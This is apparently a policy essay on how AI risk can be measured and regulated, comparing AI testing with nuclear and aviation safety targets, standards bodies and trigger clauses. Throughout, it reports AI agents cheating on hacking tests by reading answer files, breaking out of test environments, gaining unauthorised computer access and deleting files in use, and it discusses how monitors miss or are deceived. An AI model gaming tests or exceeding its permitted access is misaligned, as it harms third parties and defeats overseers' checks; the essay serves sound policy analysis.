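The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance, but small differences near the top are much less certain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a regulator could not confidently rank it above or below Gemini 4 Neon.

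Multiplying these rates by a million daily uses would not predict the number of failures per day, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios to study cheating rather than sampling at random from what customers ask agents to do. The rates also count harmless shortcuts the same as damaging ones, such as when an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Crash-test laboratories have similar commercial ties, so these ties do not necessarily discredit Gray Swan's results, but a regulator would want to check the results.

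### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic combined test results with other evidence to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

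The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards or to training for good behaviour. They did not think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

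An argument that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable. The *Risk Report* lists the possibility that important abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. If that happened, a developer using the same methods might again conclude that the risk was low, this time wrongly.

METR's other reviews show how much a conclusion depends on judgement. In May, METR (2026) reported that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its claim that models that automate research posed very low risk. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR this time saw extensive private data. It accepted that catastrophic risk from automated AI research had been low in July, but still thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning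 threshold.

### What a legal test needs

Researchers can publish a rough measurement and improve it later. A regulator that keeps a model off the market needs a more rigorous test, because the developer may challenge the result in court. Different laboratories should get the same result, and the regulator should know how often the test is wrong. Developers should not be able to pass by training their models for the test, and the score should have a demonstrated link to real harm.

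Current tests have poor repeatability. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. When the instructions did not warn against cheating, 37.1% of successful runs involved it. Two earlier audits of hacking tests found cheating in 0.3% of all runs and 3.4% of successful runs, respectively. The different denominators mean that the three figures are not directly comparable, but regulators relying on different figures could still reach very different views.

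Small changes to a test can also change its result. In Kouremetis' study, the strictest warning cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but a warning increased cheating in four models. A legal test would have to fix the exact instructions, tools and time limit, much as the US government had to specify its crash-test dummy. Laboratories could do this work now. Qiao and colleagues want countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the results are comparable and open to review.

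Testers have begun to estimate the error rates of the software that reviews their tests. If that software catches only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. AISI compared its automated cheating monitor with examples that people had identified by hand, estimated how many cases the monitor missed, and treats the monitor's results as lower bounds. NIST warns that its review tool may have missed some cheating.

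A review can miss serious incidents, as Anthropic's first search for break-ins did. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious. A regulator would also need to know how often its test fails a safe model, which is hard to measure because there is no agreed set of safe and dangerous models on which to try the test.

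Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop developers from training on them. This helps but makes it harder for another laboratory to repeat the test. A regulator could make repetition easier by letting several approved laboratories share the items in confidence and replace them regularly. Even then, a developer could train its model on close imitations of the items. Models can also cheat during the test. Those in Kouremetis' study searched the internet for published solutions and read answer files on the testers' systems. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 26.1% without cheating.

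The link between scores and real harm is the weakest of the four. Leading models beat experts on some biology benchmarks, but Hong and colleagues did not find that the models helped more novices finish the laboratory work. A score for one hazard is also a poor guide to others. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

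There is still a good case that tests are already adequate for some hazards, especially hacking. When a model breaks into a real computer during a test, testers see the harm directly instead of inferring it from a score. Bad results are also much more informative than good ones, because a single verified break-in proves that a model can and sometimes will attack, even if a thousand other runs were clean. Similarly, if testers repeatedly get past a model's refusals to help with chemical weapons, the developer can't reasonably claim that the safeguards work, whatever the exact failure rate in everyday use.

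Comparing the risk of different models is easier than measuring the risk of one in absolute terms. AISI could show that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often in simulations than earlier models did, without knowing how often any of them would attack when used by customers. A regulator could use such a result to ask for an explanation or more safeguards before release. Simulated attacks are weaker grounds for that request than real break-ins, because the model might act differently outside a simulation. AISI also switched off filters meant to block such attacks, so its result counts attempts that the filters might have stopped.

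Biology tests are further from this standard. A broken safeguard shows that a model will answer a dangerous question, but not that the answer would help a novice in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues' method could measure that help, but their trial ended in August 2025 and the results came out the following February, which is too slow to repeat before every release. It would be more practical to run a larger trial every year or so and check which of the quicker tests predicted its results. Regulators could then put more weight on those tests between trials.

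## Turning measurements into agreed standards and thresholds

Before a test result can become a legal standard, somebody has to decide what result is good enough. In the US crash test, the head injury criterion is the measure, 700 is the highest acceptable score, and seat belts and airbags are safeguards that keep a car under that limit. People debating AI often fail to separate these three things. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of 12 companies, defines capability thresholds as those "at which specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". Testers can measure whether a model has a capability. Calling the resulting risk "severe" is a judgement about how much risk people should have to accept, and choosing the mitigations is mostly engineering.

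### Why the acceptable level is a political choice

Suppose every expert agrees that a new model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, and that it will also help hospitals save ten lives a year. The expected loss is 0.1 lives a year, so on average the model saves 100 times as many people as it kills. Someone could still reasonably oppose its release for reasons that better measurement would not resolve. The people at risk may not be the patients who benefit, and nobody asked them whether they accept the risk. Many people also think that one disaster with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 separate deaths.

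Scientists can still inform the choice by estimating how much each safeguard would reduce the risk and what it would cost. They can also say how wrong their estimate of the chance of the accident might be. This matters because if the true chance were one in 100, the model would kill as many people as it saved.

AI laws and bills mostly avoid setting an acceptable level of risk. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion describe how bad a catastrophe is, but not how likely one can be before a developer has to hold back its model. Anthropic has proposed a federal bill with similar figures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, refers to "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk mitigation. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), government-licensed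 private verifiers would assess whether the largest developers achieve those levels. Unless the government defines "acceptable", the verifiers will decide how much risk the public bears.

The EU's code of practice has each developer define its own criteria for accepting a risk. METR wrote a sample policy for developers, based mainly on the code, in which the company decides for itself which risks are unacceptable. In a November 2025 version, METR (2025) warned that it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

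### How nuclear regulators chose a number

US nuclear regulators had to agree on how to estimate risk before they could set a risk threshold. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, starts with a list of events that could lead to an accident, such as a plant losing its outside electricity supply. For each event, engineers draw a tree that branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works or fails. They multiply the probabilities along each path through the tree, then add up the results for the paths that end with a damaged reactor core. The total is the core-damage frequency.

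Here is a simplified example with invented figures. A plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50. If losing all power damages the core, the yearly chance is:

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or once in 50,000 years

This assumes the generators fail independently. If a tenth of generator failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood, the answer becomes about once in 8,600 years. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out all but one of the plant's backup generators.

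The US government commissioned the first full assessment of this kind in 1972. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in 1975 and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. In 1978, reviewers concluded that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The Three Mile Island accident two months later restored interest in the method, because the study had identified small leaks and operator mistakes as important dangers.

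In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two safety goals: reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby resident's risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. Americans then had roughly a one in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal came to about one in two million. Since engineers can't observe a risk that small, the NRC later added a working target for core damage of no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. With about 94 US reactors, that target would allow about one damaged core a century.

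The commissioners chose the figure of 0.1% after several years of public debate, as a level they thought people living nearby would barely notice. No calculation could have produced it, so an opponent of nuclear power could accept all of Rasmussen's arithmetic and still reject the goal. Agreement took 14 years from the start of the study, and the goals then guided the NRC's decisions but were not binding limits on each plant.

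Rasmussen's team had almost no reactor accidents to study, so it relied on records, many from other industries, of how often pumps, valves and generators failed. Plants' own event reports later made those failure rates more accurate. The resulting estimates of meltdown risk still deserve some suspicion. At least five power reactors have melted down worldwide in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American target. The comparison is rough, because the reactors differed in design and three of the five melted down in the same disaster at Fukushima.

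### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators set a much stricter number, and European guidance explains where it came from. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could each be catastrophic, and divided the permitted risk equally among them:

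(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

The first two figures came from the accident record, but the 100 was arbitrary, according to the guidance. Settling for the existing accident rate was also a choice. Agreement again took many years. British regulators set a numerical target for automatic landing in the early 1960s, and the FAA put the one-in-a-billion figure into its guidance in 1982.

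Confirming this number by flying the aircraft would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft, under the same 3/*n* rule that applies to AI tests that find no failures. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of parts, and regulators add a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. Which target applies depends on how the manufacturer classifies each failure. Boeing classified a malfunction of the 737 MAX's MCAS software as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly, so the strictest target did not apply.

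Aviation has no accepted way to calculate a failure rate for software, because software fails in situations its designers did not foresee rather than by wearing out like a valve. Regulators therefore sort software into five levels by how much harm a failure would do, and require stricter development and testing at the higher levels. This is a more realistic approach for AI than the one-in-a-billion target, although even the strictest level relies on engineers tracing each requirement to particular lines of code, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

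### What AI has in their place

| | Method | Acceptable level | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Probabilities of failure, combined along each path to an accident | Core damage no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years | Backup cooling, containment buildings, trained operators |
| Airliners | Failure rates of parts; strict development rules for software | One in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure | Duplicate systems, no single point of failure |
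| Frontier AI models | Capability tests, attempts to break safeguards, threat models | No agreed number | Mostly chosen by each developer, such as secured weights, refusals and monitoring |

A language model has no parts like valves and pumps whose failure rates engineers could combine, but the safeguards around it are more promising candidates for this method. A developer could record how often an agent escapes its test environment, how often a monitor misses an attack and how often a human reviewer approves something dangerous. However, these failures may share a cause, just as one flood can disable two generators. A model that learns to deceive one monitor may also deceive three others that work the same way, so multiplying their failure rates would make the system look far safer than it is.

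Incident reporting could help here even if it never leads directly to a new rule. If developers reported every escape from a test environment, along with the number of tests they ran, a regulator could start to calculate a failure rate for that safeguard. These rates would go out of date much faster than failure rates for valves, because developers replace their models and monitors every few months.

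Developers can borrow good management practices from older industries more easily than numerical thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A high score would show that a company has promised to manage risk properly, but not how much risk its models pose.

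### Thresholds for deciding which models to cover

Laws can also use thresholds to define which developers or models they cover, which is separate from deciding how much risk is acceptable. Computing power is the easiest threshold to apply because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it against company records. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California sets its at 10^26.

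Both thresholds miss more models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, which is close to what the research group Epoch AI estimated for language models from 2012 to 2023. A developer that needed 10^26 operations this year could build an equally capable model with 10^25 in just over two years. The new model would be well outside California's law, and soon afterwards a similar one would fall outside the EU's presumption too. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or have a model do more computation when somebody uses it, which adds ability without adding training. Meanwhile, cheaper chips will push many ordinary models over the thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold and designate a dangerous model below it, but California's legislature would have to amend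 the statute.

A threshold based on a developer's size spares small companies heavy paperwork. California uses $500 million in annual revenue to decide which developers have the fuller duties. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the FRONTIER Act on the forum LessWrong, mentions Safe Superintelligence, a lab reportedly worth $32 billion. A lab like that could train a dangerous model before it had any customers. The FRONTIER Act would also count spending on AI, which helps, but cheaper training will let developers with small budgets build equally capable models.

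Measured capability comes closest to what lawmakers care about, and it remains useful as training becomes more efficient, since a cheap model that can break into a power grid is as dangerous as an expensive one. But cheaper training also lets more developers produce dangerous models, and a regulator can't test a model it has never heard of. A model's abilities can also change after testing, so Qiao and colleagues define frontier AI by capability, with a boundary that moves as tools, permissions and operating conditions change. That definition works in a research report, but a developer reading it in a statute could not tell whether the law applied.

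A sensible law would use computing power to decide which models need testing, and test results to decide which safeguards those models need. It should also let the regulator require tests of a model below the computing threshold when there is reason for concern. A company's size could still determine how much paperwork it files, but being small should not by itself exempt it from testing.

### Who writes standards and how they become binding

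Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, divide AI governance into five layers: laws, standards, test procedures, test tools and certification. Governments write the laws, standards organisations write the standards and procedures, researchers and industry build the tools, and developers and auditors handle certification. The framework has no separate layer for setting the acceptable level of risk. If a law only requires a system to be "safe", the standards organisation decides by default how much risk is acceptable.

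In the EU, two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. Their members are national standards organisations. When the Commission cites one of their standards in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A company may use another method but must then show that it is good enough, so most companies follow the standard. The Commission can write its own specifications if the two bodies fail to deliver a standard.

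The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that date, and in October 2025 they shortened their procedures to try to finish by the end of 2026. Companies complained that they could not prepare for requirements nobody had spelled out, which is a large part of why the EU postponed its high-risk rules. Standards for frontier models would be harder to write than these, which were for specific uses such as hiring.

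The best-known AI standard from ISO and IEC, the main international bodies, is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage AI. Certification covers a company's procedures, so a certified developer could still release a dangerous model. Agarwal and Nene also list ISO/IEC documents on measuring a classifier's accuracy and a neural network's robustness, but neither measures catastrophic risk. ISO/IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. California does a little to encourage such standards by requiring large developers to describe how they build national and international standards into their safety plans.

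The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. It is part of NIST, which is not a regulator, so its test methods become binding only if Congress or another agency requires them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that a federal plan from OpenAI relies on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that nobody has yet developed. The institute expects this work to take several years, and Congress would have to wait for the methods before it could require them.

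Nine countries and the EU launched a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members test models jointly to see how far their methods agree. The network later changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes can agree on how to measure a risk, but none of their governments has given them authority to decide how much of it is acceptable. China, which has its own national test standard, was not a founding member.

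### A common hazard scale in six months

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, calls for the US government to create a scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would write it together. They would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, along with a plan for putting it into practice. Federal examiners working inside the leading companies would check the safeguards while developers build their models.

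The document, on the Washington Sun's website, has no named author, so readers can't tell which interests shaped it or who would be accountable for the details.

Its two models are the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The nuclear categories depend mainly on how much radioactive material a building contains. Under the department's 1992 standard, about 900 grams of plutonium-239 put a facility in the middle of three categories. AI has no quantity that predicts danger nearly as well, since computing power is only a rough guide.

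The biosafety levels are a better precedent because they use several criteria instead of one number. Experts assign a microbe to one of four levels based on how easily it spreads, how sick it makes people and whether a treatment exists. Each level has its own equipment and working practices. Experts had plenty of incidents to learn from, as a survey published in 1976 had collected 3,921 cases of infections caught in laboratories. Even so, the CDC, which had ranked microbes by hazard in 1974, took until 1984 to publish its guide to the four levels with the National Institutes of Health.

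Six months is still a plausible deadline for a first version. The agencies could build on developers' policies, which METR found already link dangerous capabilities to stronger security and limits on use. The national laboratories also know things about weapons that a private standards committee cannot. The closest comparison is the EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted in about ten months, two months past their deadline.

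Six months is far too short to show that the levels track real harm. The agencies could use verified break-ins from 2026 to check the levels for hacking. But they would have to guess how much a model with a given biology test score would help an attacker, and they have even less evidence for loss of control. Testing the scale against incidents would also require more detailed reports than California's. The proposal also doesn't specify how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place, which is a political choice that would still have to be made.

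Waiting for a fully tested scale also carries risks. Under the SAFE AI Act, a bill with government-set safety standards, most measures would take effect only after 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The agencies could reasonably publish a provisional scale in six months if they labelled the loss-of-control levels as guesses and set a date to revise them. They should not let a developer use a low rating on that first scale as proof that its model is safe.

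### The influence of the companies being regulated

Much of the material for AI standards comes from the companies that would have to follow them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that legislation now draws on developers' own policies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the more demanding US state bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Developers also propose laws directly, as OpenAI did in June 2026 with *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

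Companies have an advantage inside standards committees too. The work takes years and is usually unpaid, so a company that can spare an engineer can take part when a small charity can't afford to. In CEN and CENELEC, consumer groups and trade unions can take part with EU funding, but only the national standards organisations vote.

Standards can be too weak, and companies can also use them against competitors. In the early 1970s, an executive of the company that dominated the US market for a boiler safety device sat on the committee responsible for that part of the national boiler code. He helped draft a question to the committee about a rival's design, and the committee's chairman wrote a reply that made the design sound unsafe. The company's salespeople showed the reply to customers. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the engineering society that ran the code liable under competition law.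 A large AI developer could similarly support a test that its own models pass and that a smaller rival can't afford to run.

Excluding developers would be a mistake, though, because they know how their models fail, and a committee without them might write a test that any model could cheat. In an August framework, ARI (2026) proposes that companies contribute but that the government set binding standards, using industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent experts. Government examiners would check compliance at first, and private verifiers would help only once there is a market for them that "can resist capture". In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for standards set by "the government, not AI companies".

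Companies can still have too much influence when a government sets the standards, as Boeing did over what the FAA knew. Standard-setting works better if companies help with the test method and the safeguards but have no vote on the acceptable level of risk. A developer's engineer may be the best person to explain how to run a hacking test. But if that developer's model attacks outside computers in 2% of runs, the developer should not help decide whether the limit is 1% or 3%. Officials who answer to voters should set that limit and publish their reasons, who advised them, and who paid the advisers.

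## Whether binding rules must wait for better evidence

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to assess their models' risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audit, before releasing them. The bill would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he wanted rules based on firmer evidence. He commissioned the expert study that became the California report. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which requires safety plans and incident reports but no proof that a model is safe.

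### The argument for gathering evidence first

Supporters of this order worry that an early rule could lock in a bad practice. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe this risk as one side of an "evidence dilemma". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adds that evidence about new risks and safeguards is often slow to emerge. For example, a 2023 rule on testing chatbots' answers would probably have missed agents that break into computers.

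But early decisions that leave safety out can also do lasting damage, and the choice to have no rule may last too. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the internet, whose designers wrote its first protocols for a small, trusted community. In 1988, a graduate student released a program meant to count the connected machines, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The weaknesses it exposed remained because they were by then part of the network's design.

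The next premise is that disclosure produces evidence at little cost, because companies already collect much of the information for their own use. Outsiders could learn a lot from it. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on what they told the public. The average score was 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models after release.

Finally, supporters argue that strict rules can follow once the evidence exists. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a 2024 article in which Bommasani and 16 co-authors wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Such evidence can be gathered before anyone dies. The California report accepts simulations, modelling and historical comparisons, and points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon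 explode to know that it would cause extensive harm.

### What waiting is worth

AEI's *The Value of Waiting* makes the case for delay in financial terms. A regulator that waits keeps the option to act later with better information, and passing a rule gives up some of that flexibility.

Suppose a rule would cost $30 million a year. There is a 50% chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule would prevent $100 million of harm a year. Over ten years, passing it now is worth 10 × (0.5 × 100 − 30) = $200 million on average. If legislators wait a year, learn the truth and pass the rule only if the danger is real, the average is 0.5 × 9 × (100 − 30) = $315 million. Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the result:

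| Assumption | Pass now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is permanent and the year reveals the truth | $200 million | $315 million |
| Legislators can repeal the rule after a year | $335 million | $315 million |
| The year reveals nothing, so they pass the rule anyway | $200 million | $180 million |
| A real danger also causes a $400 million disaster in the first year unless the rule is in force | $400 million | $315 million |

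Legislators can make a rule easier to repeal by giving it an expiry date. Whether a year of waiting would reveal the truth, and whether a disaster might come first, depends on how AI companies behave and what their models can do.

### Why waiting may not produce the evidence

Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, according to Casper and colleagues. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Without a duty to investigate and keep records, some evidence will never exist. US chemical makers similarly had reason not to test their products.

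A good record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986. The fleet had completed 24, but 24 flights without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 12%, by the same calculation that applies to AI tests without failures.

Industry also influences which evidence reaches governments. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy reports, found that industry voices carried disproportionate weight and that the reports rarely considered slowing or refusing AI. Comments on federal policy look more balanced. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal citations than other commenters. But these groups can cite only published work, so they can't fill the gaps in what companies disclose.

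The most serious charge is that demands for proof can be a delaying tactic. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but publicly stressed uncertainty and funded groups that called for more studies. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

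Casper and colleagues suspect a similar conflict of interest in the 2024 article, because five of its 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. In October 2024, the authors added a note that several of them had affiliations the article had not listed. These ties are a reason to check the argument, but they don't make it wrong. The California report gives the same tobacco example and concludes that outsiders must verify companies' claims.

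Waiting can also make a later rule harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan that would let governments halt AI development if they judged the risk unacceptable. They would ban training above a computing threshold, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and track chip production. People could keep using existing models as long as none was catastrophically dangerous. Once such a model existed, governments would also have to monitor any small cluster that could run it.

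Even so, Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone limits on what developers may do. Their paper makes a strong case against postponing disclosure and testing, but a much weaker case for requiring approval now.

### The case against even reporting duties

Some critics think reporting duties already go too far. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer warns that a sweeping duty would burden developers, invite lawsuits and collect information of little use. He would focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. That resembles California's approach, which was too narrow to require a report of the Hugging Face breach. In the same article, Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argues that good statistics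 protect careful companies because without them the public blames the whole industry for its worst member.

AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* goes further and opposes licensing. It argues that Anthropic needed no government order to deal with the dangers of its Mythos model. Anthropic found them in its own tests and gave a small group of companies access to the model so they could improve their defences. AEI attributes this response to Anthropic's reputation and commercial interests, and fears that licences would push developers towards making similar products.

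Mythos is a good example of self-regulation, but the company involved looked for the problem and acted on it. A legal duty matters most for developers that don't look, or whose staff don't pass on what they find, as happened at OpenAI.

Thierer still opposed broad controls after the summer's incidents. In September 2026, he and Nicholas Thielman published *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*, an attack on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. They called its measures some of the most radical in American legislative history. Someone could agree with them about that bill and still support a narrow requirement to test models.

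### Rules that produce evidence

Governments can also impose binding duties whose main purpose is to produce evidence. Casper and colleagues separate "process" rules, which govern how developers work, from "substantive" rules, which limit what they can do. In food law, requiring a nutrition label is a process rule and banning an ingredient is a substantive one. They list 15 process rules for AI. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine in full and the United States had one, a government AI institute.

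Registration is among the least burdensome binding rules. A developer would tell the government about every model above a computing or cost threshold, including models it never plans to release. A badly chosen threshold would make some companies do unnecessary paperwork. But the government would learn how many such models exist, which would help it interpret the number of incidents.

Mandatory testing costs more. A law could require every developer to run the same published tests before release and report the results, without setting a pass mark. Regulators could then see which scores predicted later incidents and choose a pass mark based on those scores. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls for public, standardised testing tools. Taylor, who set up the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that mathematicians could independently check the proofs behind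 OpenAI's new results, but methods for checking AI systems lag far behind what the systems can do.

Casper and colleagues respond to complaints about cost by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do risk assessments. That is a good answer for those three companies, but a small developer would feel the expense more.

Outside researchers need legal protection as well as access. Many companies' terms of service forbid attempts to break a model's safeguards, even for safety research. Bommasani and colleagues report that more than 350 researchers and advocates asked in March 2024 for a "safe harbor" from bans and lawsuits. Limiting this protection to people who follow set rules for disclosing flaws would make it harder for attackers to use it as an excuse.

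In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock combine several of these measures with hiring experts and building capacity for pre-release testing. They want governments to start now because institutions take a long time to build. Bullock (2026) says the UK's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its US counterpart. Bullock admits that libertarians may expect an agency with new powers to look for reasons to use them, and that people who are confident the benefits of strict rules outweigh the drawbacks will find the plan too weak.

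The weakness of all these duties is that nobody has to act on the evidence.

### A clause that tightens the rules automatically

A trigger clause sets the response to an event in advance, so people who disagree about how likely the event is can still agree on what should happen if it occurs. A sceptic who does not expect the event gives up little by agreeing.

Bank regulation has a similar mechanism. Under Basel III, the international rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, regulators can make banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes AI requirements that tighten when capabilities surge and relax in calmer periods. It would track these surges with an index that combines the growth of a score for the largest labs with results from dangerous-capability tests and agent benchmarks. Basel's formula for setting the extra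 capital is only a guide, however, and national authorities decide whether to follow it.

Incidents could also be triggers. Kwon and Casper suggest that patterns of worrying behaviour in incident reports could require a new assessment. Here is an invented clause of that kind:

> If two covered developers report within 12 months that an AI model gained unauthorised access to a computer outside their control, a release restriction takes effect 30 days after the second report. Under this restriction, no covered developer may release a new frontier model until an approved outside assessor has measured how often the model attempts such access and confirmed that the developer's monitoring detects at least 95% of planted attempts. The restriction expires after 24 months unless the agency renews it.

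The clause fairly clearly covers the Hugging Face breach. It probably does not cover Anthropic's accidental visa applications, because anyone may submit a form on a public website. The term "new frontier model" is vaguer, since developers update their models constantly. Even "95%" needs more detail. If the assessor plants 20 attempts and requires the monitor to catch at least 19, a monitor that catches only 85% of attempts on average will pass about 18% of the time.

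A bigger problem is that developers could game the clause. After one developer has reported, the next knows that its report will delay everyone's releases, including its own, so it has a strong reason to keep quiet or to argue that the access was authorised. A developer with a model almost ready could also rush it out during the 30 days, and one with nothing to release could report a doubtful case to hold up its rivals. The clause would work better if confirmed reports from victims and government testers also counted, and if the penalty for hiding an incident were worse than a delayed release.

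The clause would also have taken effect slowly in 2026. OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on July 21 and Anthropic announced its own cases on July 30, so the duty would have begun on August 29, three months after an OpenAI team noticed the first signs. If the clause had counted only reports that SB 53 requires, it would probably not have taken effect.

Thirty days is also too short to train assessors or invent a test method. If the assessors and method weren't ready, the clause would either block all releases or force the agency to suspend the clause, so the preparation that Winter and Bullock recommend has to come first. Even a well-prepared clause is too slow for an imminent catastrophe, and ARI wants federal experts to have emergency powers. A clause also can't prevent the event that first triggers it, so a sensible one would respond to near misses and test results rather than wait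 for a catastrophe.

### Which premises the incidents of 2026 affect

The incidents are evidence of some risks that critics said nobody had observed, but not of others. In 2024, a group of California's members of Congress opposed SB 1047 partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues now describe some previously hypothetical risks as documented concerns. Agents broke out of test environments at several companies, which is enough evidence to justify a narrow rule on those environments, but it is not evidence about biological weapons or mass casualties.

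They also support the premise that disclosure is useful, since OpenAI's account led other companies to find incidents of their own. But those disclosures did not result from SB 53, so they are better evidence for disclosure in general than for California's version of it.

Strict rules are less certain to follow. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents, according to Hoefer. The next day, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents. The government responded quickly, but with more reporting and voluntary advice rather than strict rules.

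The incidents provide almost no evidence about two premises. No government had imposed a strict release rule on frontier models, so nobody could observe whether such a rule would have locked in a bad practice. Companies were also able to study these failures afterwards, which may not be possible after a catastrophe.

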